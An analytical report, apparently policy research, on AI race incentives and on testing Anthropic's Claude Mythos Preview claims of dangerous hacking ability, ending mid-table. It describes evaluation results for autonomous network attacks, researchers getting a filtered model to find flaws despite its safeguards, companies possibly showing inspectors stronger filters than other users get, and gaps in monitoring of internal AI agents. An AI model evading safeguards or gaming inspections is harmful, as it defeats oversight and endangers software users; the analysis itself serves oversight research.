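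The result depends on how much more a company gains from a public warning than from a confidential report. A government can offer the same payment for either, but a confidential report brings no favourable publicity. If publicity added 1 to the value of a public warning, an advanced company would give up 1.25 by reporting confidentially, and the chance of pursuit would be about 42 per cent.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Ding assumes that the confidential channel never leaks, but news of Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it. If a report stays secret, people outside the channel learn nothing from it about the danger or how careful the company is.

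Anthropic warned the public about its Mythos model but sent details of unfixed software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the people responsible for the software learn about a flaw before everyone else. A confidential system between countries would need more rules and institutions. A proposal in War on the Rocks would require AI laboratories and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports and could request an inspection if the evidence suggested a breach.

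### When rivals doubt the evidence

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, drops the assumption that warnings are trustworthy. In the model, two AI companies each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company may disclose evidence selectively to make the danger look worse, so its rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down.

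The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that something stays as it is well after the conditions for a change have arrived. In this trap, both companies fear losing their positions in the race, so they set their thresholds for action too high, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a trap can arise. A safety project costs each company 10 and would save it 100 if the danger is real. If both companies start one, the project is worthwhile for each when the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. A company that starts alone also loses 40 because its rival pulls ahead, so starting alone is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50 per cent. If each expects the other to wait, neither will act on strong evidence of a 30 per cent chance of danger, although both would be better off if they acted together.

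A company can undermine trust in shared evidence by choosing what to disclose. A harmless model that gives an alarming result in one test out of ten will, on average, give two in twenty tests. A rival that sees only those two can't tell whether they mean anything until it knows about the other eighteen. A promise to publish every result would therefore also help a company convince its competitors.

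Warnings are most credible to rivals that are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A company with a similar model can run similar tests, so a sender who exaggerates risks being caught. But the companies best able to check a warning are also likely to be close enough to catch up, and by Ding's result these have the strongest reason to try. Outside evaluators could help by checking the evidence for companies that can't, so that a company doesn't need an equally dangerous model to believe a warning.

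### Whether shared danger slows a race

Even a rival that fully believes a warning may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a race between two companies in which the first to deploy wins nearly everything, but a disaster would hurt both. Tan argues that the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter either company, because each would suffer it whoever deployed first.

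Suppose the first deployment has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each company loses 100, and otherwise gains 20 for the company that deploys. Deploying first is worth −16 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −30. If each company would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the figures are −286 and −300. Deploying first is still better by 14, although both companies would be better off if neither deployed.

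Tan uses "warning shots" to mean limited disasters rather than company announcements, and expects them to leave the race unchanged unless they alter its rewards. Two remedies in the model are making a company that deploys unsafely pay for the harm and sharing the winner's prize.

The conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If a company can reduce the danger by holding back, and its rival may do the same in response, a larger danger gives both a reason to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this situation with a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company's technology is ahead of that research. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

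When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is intermediate, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium. In this model, the prospect of losing its own future profits is enough to deter a company, even if it doesn't care about the public.

The two economists then add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to speed up secretly.

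Applying their formulas to invented rates gives a sense of how much detection matters. In this example, each company's profits grow by 20 per cent a year if it develops at full speed and shrink by 10 per cent a year if its rival does. Companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. The risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety.

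| Annual risk while ahead of safety | Longest delay at which joint slowing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Below 5 per cent, racing together is worth the risk to both companies, so better monitoring doesn't help. From 10 per cent upwards, the added risk from a secret sprint would outweigh a company's gain, even if its rival never found out. Between these levels, joint slowing lasts only if each company would discover the other's cheating soon enough. In a faster industry, with all the rates ten times higher, they would have a tenth as long to discover it.

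Quick detection makes joint slowing possible, but in the version with delays, joint racing also remains possible however short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators such as METR in companies to reveal progress before deployment. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators continuing access would serve that purpose if rivals could rely on the evaluators' reports.

A declared escalation can also shorten the time rivals take to learn what a new model can do. Because Anthropic announced Mythos without releasing it to the public, competitors learned about its abilities sooner than they would have from a normal launch. In Ding's model, such news can make a rival speed up, because the rival chooses its pace only once and has no agreement to protect. If companies already expect each other to slow down, the same news can reassure them that nobody is hiding a large lead.

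A modest increase in transparency can also backfire, even where a large one would help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that would each like to stop if their rival did, but aren't sure that the rival is rational. When trust is low, they race until a disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately. Slightly faster detection can make that outcome unstable, because each company then loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early becomes stable again.

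### What rivals did after Mythos

On 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer requests from security professionals and can examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

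SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described the launch as OpenAI's response to Mythos. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, also called the model an apparent response to Mythos, but noted that the access programme had begun in February.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on 5 February, with identity checks, an invitation-only route to less restricted models and $10 million in credits for defenders. According to SQ Magazine, Altman wrote the same day that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI had therefore declared its own escalation and chosen its general approach two months before Anthropic's warning.

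OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the April announcement, attributes the expansion to more capable models that the company planned to release over the following months. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but its statement that OpenAI doesn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" reads like a criticism of Anthropic for hand-picking its partners. On 7 May, OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

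OpenAI may have planned all of this before April, but it may also have brought the announcement forward or reworded it because of Mythos. A company could conceivably adapt an existing model within a week, and the March leak had given competitors longer than that to react. Companies don't always explain their motives, so OpenAI's silence about Anthropic isn't strong evidence either way.

Even if Mythos caused it, the expansion may not have been pursuit in Ding's sense, because giving defenders access to a model is different from starting a more dangerous training run early. The distinction isn't perfect, since giving more people a less restricted model could also help an attacker who got past the identity checks.

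There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of competitors' progress, but it comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company came to solve a famous problem about the motion of fluids. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Inspired by the rumours and by a jump in its own model's performance, it started work on all the open prize problems. After its agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, it moved them to Navier–Stokes itself, and they found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

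OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. They had solved a different problem from the one OpenAI thought they had. So even inaccurate news about a competitor can redirect a company's effort within a day. But this rumour was about a mathematical achievement and included no warning of danger. OpenAI had also been training the model since 28 August, so the rumour affected how the company used the model but can't explain why it built it.

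Chinese companies may also be trying to match Mythos. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance was said to be developing a rival model. ByteDance would have had commercial reasons to do so even without Anthropic's warning. But a commentary in China-US Focus argues that the Mythos episode made independent technology more urgent because China might be shut out of advanced AI. If so, Anthropic's decision about who could use the model may have encouraged competitors more than its description of the danger did.

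### Rivals that copy the caution

Competitors can also copy a company's precautions. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced its first might be an example, though companies had other reasons to adopt them, including METR's proposal and, later, California's law. Karnofsky (2024) described significant interest from governments and industry leaders in commitments that tie particular safeguards to particular abilities.

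Companies can also issue similar warnings close together because their models reach similar abilities at about the same time. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* notes that Google reported its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. OpenAI made its first declaration about biological weapons two months after Anthropic did, but its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so it might well have done so without Anthropic's example.

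A rival that speeds up hasn't necessarily rejected caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, a company that is behind develops at full speed until it draws level, and both then keep pace with safety research. An outsider who looked only at the first few months after the leader slowed down would see the rival catching up, whether or not it was going to slow down later. If the rival is going to race regardless, slowing down can be a mistake for the leader. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing throughout.

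### What would show that a warning caused pursuit

Showing that a warning caused a rival to speed up requires knowing what the rival would have done without it. Stamos's forecast in Platformer that downloadable models would catch up in about six months gives a rough baseline. A competitor that matched Mythos after six months would have moved no faster than he expected without a push to catch up. Matching it after three months would be better evidence that the warning had an effect, but the forecast could have been wrong.

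The most useful records would be a competitor's plans from before it heard the warning. Ding recommends comparing companies' actions against their existing schedules for computing and deployment. Suppose that after a warning about hacking, companies with competing models start their training runs an average of 15 days earlier than planned, while companies working on unrelated kinds of AI start theirs 9 days early, perhaps because new chips arrived ahead of schedule. The 6-day difference is a reasonable estimate of the warning's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed their plans by similar amounts.

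Researchers would have to measure competitors' reactions from the date when they first learned about the model. For Mythos, comparing the weeks before and after 7 April would treat any reaction to the March leak as something competitors had already planned, and so understate the effect. Internal messages could help establish when competitors learned about the model and why they changed their plans, although employees may use a competitor's warning to justify something they already wanted to do.

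To find out which companies stay silent, an oversight body would need confidential records of every safety evaluation, including those that never led to a warning. In Ding's example, public announcements would show that advanced companies issued 60 per cent of the warnings, but only the confidential records would show that they made 70 per cent of the dangerous findings.

A law requiring companies to publish dangerous findings that they had previously been free to withhold could provide another test. Ding's model predicts more pursuit after each published finding under such a law, because advanced companies could no longer hide their findings. Researchers could compare rivals' responses before and after the change. They would also have to check whether companies had started running fewer tests, because companies that test less may find fewer dangers to publish.

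## Testing the claim of dangerous capability: Claude Mythos Preview

Investors, officials and rivals reacted to Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders could check most of it. Over the next few months, a government institute, two security companies and several other groups each tested part of the claim.

It helps to ask separately whether Mythos was dangerous, whether it was more dangerous than models already on sale, and whether restricting it gave defenders time they could use. Evidence on one of these questions often has little bearing on the others. Withholding a dangerous model protects hardly anyone if equally dangerous models are already on sale, and even a model far ahead of those may not be worth withholding if defenders can't use the extra time.

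### What Anthropic claimed and what it could show

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out Anthropic's technical case on the day of the announcement. It reported that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had set it to work overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning.

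Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A flaw is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check on the size of a message. An exploit is a working method for using that mistake to crash the program or take it over, and many flaws never lead to one.

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. In another internal test, which covered about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any.

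The team also described a few finds in detail. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but the team pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Some of the examples were less flattering. A 16-year-old flaw in a popular video library would be hard to exploit, and Mythos failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' programs apart.

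Anthropic held back nearly everything else. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

To compensate, Anthropic published hashes of some of the unreleased reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Changing the document changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string. When Anthropic publishes a report, readers can use the hash to check that it is the one the company held in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the people responsible for the software.

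A hash proves that a document existed, but not that the flaw in it is real or serious. The deadline is also counted from when Anthropic reports the flaw, so the company has some control over the date. A dishonest company could publish hashes for a hundred reports and then say nothing about the ninety that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's public ledger makes that harder because it keeps withdrawn entries and marks them as withdrawn.

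### Attacks on an undefended network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

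The harder kind of test simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos didn't finish a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

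These networks had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked much of the protective software that real companies use. AISI gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack, and didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

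In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10.

The version matters because Anthropic's claim was about the model it had given to its partners. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Logan Graham, who heads Project Glasswing at Anthropic, as saying that AISI used this version in the retest. The better-known April result therefore came from an earlier version and probably understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was restricting.

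Six successes in ten attempts, against three in ten for GPT-5.5, is weak evidence by itself that Mythos was better. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, one would beat the other by at least three successes about 37 per cent of the time. AISI's shorter tasks couldn't show which model was better either, because both solved nearly all of the longest of them.

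### How far a result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 per cent chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence was about equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind, however impressive it looks.

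Suppose a reader thinks, after hearing Anthropic's side, that there is a 50 per cent chance Mythos was dangerous, meaning that selling it without safeguards to anyone would have made serious attacks much easier. The reader thinks a dangerous model would have a 90 per cent chance of doing as well as Mythos did in AISI's April test. A model that posed little danger would have a 30 per cent chance, since the test network was undefended and so a fairly easy target. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the reader should now think there is a 75 per cent chance that Mythos was dangerous.

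Passing a test with active defenders could have been stronger evidence that the model was dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model had only a 50 per cent chance of passing such a test, and a model that posed little danger had a 5 per cent chance. A pass would have had a likelihood ratio of 10 and raised the reader's belief that the model was dangerous from 50 to 91 per cent. AISI has said it is developing simulations with active defences because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

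Some people argued instead that GPT-5.5 had gone on general sale without causing a catastrophe, although it did about as well as Mythos on many tests. This is only weak evidence against the danger. Attackers need time to learn to use a new tool, and victims may not notice or report an attack for months, so the first weeks were likely to be quiet even if the models were dangerous. If the chance of a few quiet weeks was 80 per cent with dangerous models and 95 per cent with safe ones, the likelihood ratio is about 0.84, which lowers the reader's belief that the models are dangerous from 75 to 72 per cent.

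### Small models and the same flaws

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how small, cheap models responded when AISLE showed them the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

All eight models spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the whole explanation, another recovered part of it, and a third declared the code secure. Fort concluded that much of the ability to analyse flaws was already widely available, and that an AI security product's advantage lies in the system built around the model.

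AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits from the conclusion. But Fort acknowledged the main limitation, that the experiments didn't show the models could discover and exploit the flaw by themselves. The models received the relevant piece of code, with some explanation of where its data came from, while Mythos first had to find that code among all the rest.

Two days after the announcement, Fort added a check prompted by a reader, who had noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after the flaw had been fixed. AISLE gave six models the flawed and the repaired code, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but only one labelled the repaired code safe every time, and three never did. A report of a flaw in this code from any of those three has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the model gives the same answer whether or not the flaw is there.

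Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their reasoning was fluent, but none of them produced the method Mythos had used to get around a tight limit on space. Several suggested other approaches, which AISLE didn't test. Fort accepted that Mythos was ahead in this kind of inventive engineering, though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models could use tools.

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, replied on 17 April. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that AISLE had described the flaws so precisely that the models only had to confirm them. Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. No model gave a fully correct answer in eight attempts at each flaw.

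The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw. Opus 4.6 identified all three elements of the OpenBSD flaw in one of eight attempts and two of them in the other seven. All three flagship models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. Semgrep's headline, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", therefore overstates the FreeBSD result, unless being shown the right function counts as such a hint. It is a big hint, because an operating system contains a huge number of functions.

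Semgrep also had a commercial interest. It found that an AI did better when conventional software picked out suspicious code for it to examine than when it was given a whole file, and it admitted that this result was "not unwelcome". Both companies found that what surrounds the model matters a great deal, which is roughly what each of them sells. Both also published their prompts or detailed results, so readers can check them for mistakes.

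Neither company ran Mythos under the same conditions. Anthropic's agents could run the software and test their guesses, and they made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over different files. Nobody has published how often Mythos would find the flaw if it had eight tries at the right file. If it succeeded one time in twenty, it would fail all eight tries about two-thirds of the time. So the older models' failures are to be expected if Mythos was much better, but they wouldn't be very surprising if it was only a little better.

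### Finding flaws and exploiting them

By June there was enough public evidence to separate the two skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons that rated the two models equal had used the older version of Mythos, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

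The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, according to Epoch AI, a research group. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in usage, so many more people were looking for flaws. An older model might have found many of the same ones if somebody had paid for an equally large search.

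Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mythos found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It produced five reports, only one of which described a real vulnerability, and that one was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. There may have been little left to find, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and other AI scanners had already examined it.

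The outside evidence is strongest on the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and Anthropic's own emphasis is consistent with this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability had worried them most.

The next table applies Bayes' rule to the claim that Mythos was much better than the models on sale in early April at the combined task of finding and exploiting flaws. The alternative is that it was only slightly better. The reader again starts by giving each a probability of 50 per cent.

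| Evidence | Chance if a large advance | Chance if a small advance | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to finish the attack simulation | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Small models recognise the flaws in isolated code | 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 64% |
| Older models miss the flaws in whole files | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 73% |
| Only one minor flaw in curl | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 66% |
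| Retest and new exploit tests | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 88% |

Sceptics had most reason to like AISLE's result, but it lowers the reader's belief by only 3 percentage points. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Small models could probably have done the easier task whether Mythos was a large or small advance.

AISLE would have had much stronger evidence if a small model had searched the whole of OpenBSD, found the flaw and built a working attack. Assuming that result had a 5 per cent chance if Mythos was a large advance and a 40 per cent chance if it was a small one, it would have lowered the probability of a large advance from 67 per cent to 20 per cent.

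The rows of the table aren't independent. The retest repeated a simulation from April, so much of its result was predictable, and treating it as entirely new would count the same success twice. The chances in the last row are meant to allow for this. That row concerns attacks, so it matters little to a reader interested only in the model's ability to find flaws, who would end up at about 66 per cent or a little lower.

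In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Schneier says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He is right that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about flaws they couldn't see. But the public evidence on finding flaws is too mixed to support such a flat denial, and he doesn't address the evidence about exploits.

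### How long the lead lasted

If Mythos was well ahead, withholding it could give defenders time, but only until attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI saw such skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. On that view, other developers would reach the same level without trying to build a hacking tool.

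Judging by AISI's first set of tests, Mythos Preview was about three weeks ahead of models on general sale. Its lead in building exploits was longer, and in June the version available to Anthropic's partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5. The restriction therefore delayed attackers more if they needed new exploits for a well-tested browser than if they were targeting an undefended network. For undefended networks, GPT-5.5 was nearly as useful to them by the end of April.

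The fast catch-up doesn't show that Mythos was harmless, though some people take it as proof of hype. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable, it's more likely that both models were dangerous. The catch-up does weaken the case that Anthropic's restriction could protect anyone for long by itself.

The American government seems to have worried about more than one company's models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

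Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem for defenders, because the developer can't take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. The same gap, counted from April, would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos between August and November. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the gap could have widened.

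### What defenders did with the time

Extra time is useful only if people use it to fix flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Big companies can fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla did. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which compares companies with and without access, also suggests that attackers exploited fewer unfixed flaws in the partners' products.

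Fixes came slowly for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97, or 6 per cent. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic expected more fixes soon. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

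The share has grown since, but so has the backlog. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws, including some found by its other models, and knew of fixes for 629 (12 per cent). Maintainers fixed about 3 flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Another two months of restriction would therefore have added only about 200 fixes to open-source software. The number of people able to check and repair code limited progress. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. That shift was probably more useful to volunteers than a longer delay would have been.

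The flaws were mostly real, but fewer were serious than Anthropic first suggested. In April, its contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the people who maintain the software. Among the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

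These aren't the same flaws, and maintainers may prefer to play down faults in their own work. They also know better than a contractor whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code. Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, and that the ledger contained more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so competes to some extent with free lists like Anthropic's, but anyone can repeat the count.

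By November, outside firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. That is strong evidence that Mythos found a large number of real flaws. It is a much weaker answer to Garrity, because the figure includes real bugs that maintainers may see no need to fix. The record also suggests that Anthropic's early count of "critical" flaws was somewhat inflated, either because the model misjudged their severity or because the company was willing to publish the model's judgements.

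### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes the company's head of product management for research saying the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in its safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

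Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such models, but that it looked forward to a general release in the near future, once it had built them. The short interval could mean that the safeguards were almost finished in May, or that the company lowered its standards because of the listing. Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch and had set the filters to block many harmless requests. Both steps are consistent with a serious effort to finish in time, but also with Anthropic having chosen the date first.

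On 12 June the government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

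Anthropic was now making much the same argument that AISLE had made against it in April, that weaker models could do what Anthropic's model had done. The same objection applies, because reproducing a known result is easier than finding it. But the argument is stronger in the case of Amazon's report, because Anthropic needed to show only that these particular results didn't require an unusually capable model, not that Fable 5 had no dangerous abilities behind its filters.

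Under Bayes' rule, the June release seems to be weak evidence about whether Anthropic's April warning was sincere. Some observers saw the release as proof that the warning had been a sales tactic, and others could see it as the company doing what it had said it would. Suppose a reader starts with a 60 per cent belief that Anthropic was sincere, and considers what a sincere company and an insincere one might each have done by mid-June.

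| What the company might have done | Chance if sincere | Chance if opportunistic | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the model from general sale | 35% | 10% | 84% |
| Released it with strong safeguards | 60% | 50% | 64% |
| Released it with few safeguards | 5% | 40% | 16% |

Releasing the model with safeguards was the most likely choice for both sincere and opportunistic companies, so it raises the reader's belief in sincerity by only 4 points. An opportunistic company would have wanted to sell the model while the publicity was fresh, and after such a public warning it could hardly have done that without visible filters. The row applies only if the safeguards were strong. A reader who couldn't tell strong filters from weak ones would have to combine the last two rows, and would then lower their belief in sincerity from 60 per cent to 52 per cent.

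## Checking safeguards and punishing false statements

Outsiders could judge Mythos's hacking ability by giving it a network to attack. Judging whether Fable 5's filters are strong, or whether Anthropic's security controls would stop a thief, is much harder. In the separation condition, this difficulty lowers p, the chance that someone exposes a pretence. The law largely determines how much of the penalty, F, an exposed company faces.

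### Why safeguards are harder to check than abilities

Testers need only one success to show that a model can do something dangerous, but to show that a safeguard works, they have to show that it works every time. Suppose a filter lets through one attack in 200. If testers try 300 typical attacks, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the filter will stop them all, but criminals who try 10,000 should expect about 50 to succeed. Criminals may also find kinds of attack that the testers never thought of.

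Safeguards are partly secret, since a full description would help attackers, and they keep changing. A model's test score still describes the version tested, but a filter's score may be out of date within a week, because the company can retrain the filter, exempt more customers from it or loosen it after complaints. Many of these changes are reasonable, but outsiders usually can't see them.

A company may also use weaker safeguards where outsiders can't look. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. If so, someone who tested only the public version of ChatGPT would have learned nothing about the protections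 around the models that carried out the attack. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company.

An inspector may see different safeguards from the ones other users get. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, gives the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how hard such checks can be. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during them. An AI company that knew which accounts belonged to inspectors could similarly apply its full filters only to those accounts.

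### What an inspector would need

Inspectors need a standard precise enough to show when a company has violated it. OpenAI said in its framework that it would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack in July, several experts thought the models involved had reached that level (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, thought a plain reading of this criterion covered the attack, but conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

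The inspector also needs access to the safeguards as they actually run, including those on models the company hasn't released, and to records of when anyone changed them. Independence is important too, because someone who hopes for another contract from the company or owns shares in it has a reason to overlook problems.

Checks have to be repeated and hard to predict. Suppose a company switches off an expensive filter for 30 days a year. One check on a random day has about an 8 per cent chance of catching it, and twelve checks on random days have about a 64 per cent chance. If the company knows the dates in advance, it can switch the filter on for the checks. With a log that the company can't alter, an inspector could find the gap on any later visit.

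Finally, the inspector must be free to publish bad results, or outsiders will hear only about good ones. Announcing when each inspection takes place would help even if some details have to stay secret, because outsiders would notice if no verdict followed.

### Who checks now

The existing arrangements differ mainly in who controls the checker.

| Form of checking | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who decides what to publish |
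|---|---|---|---|
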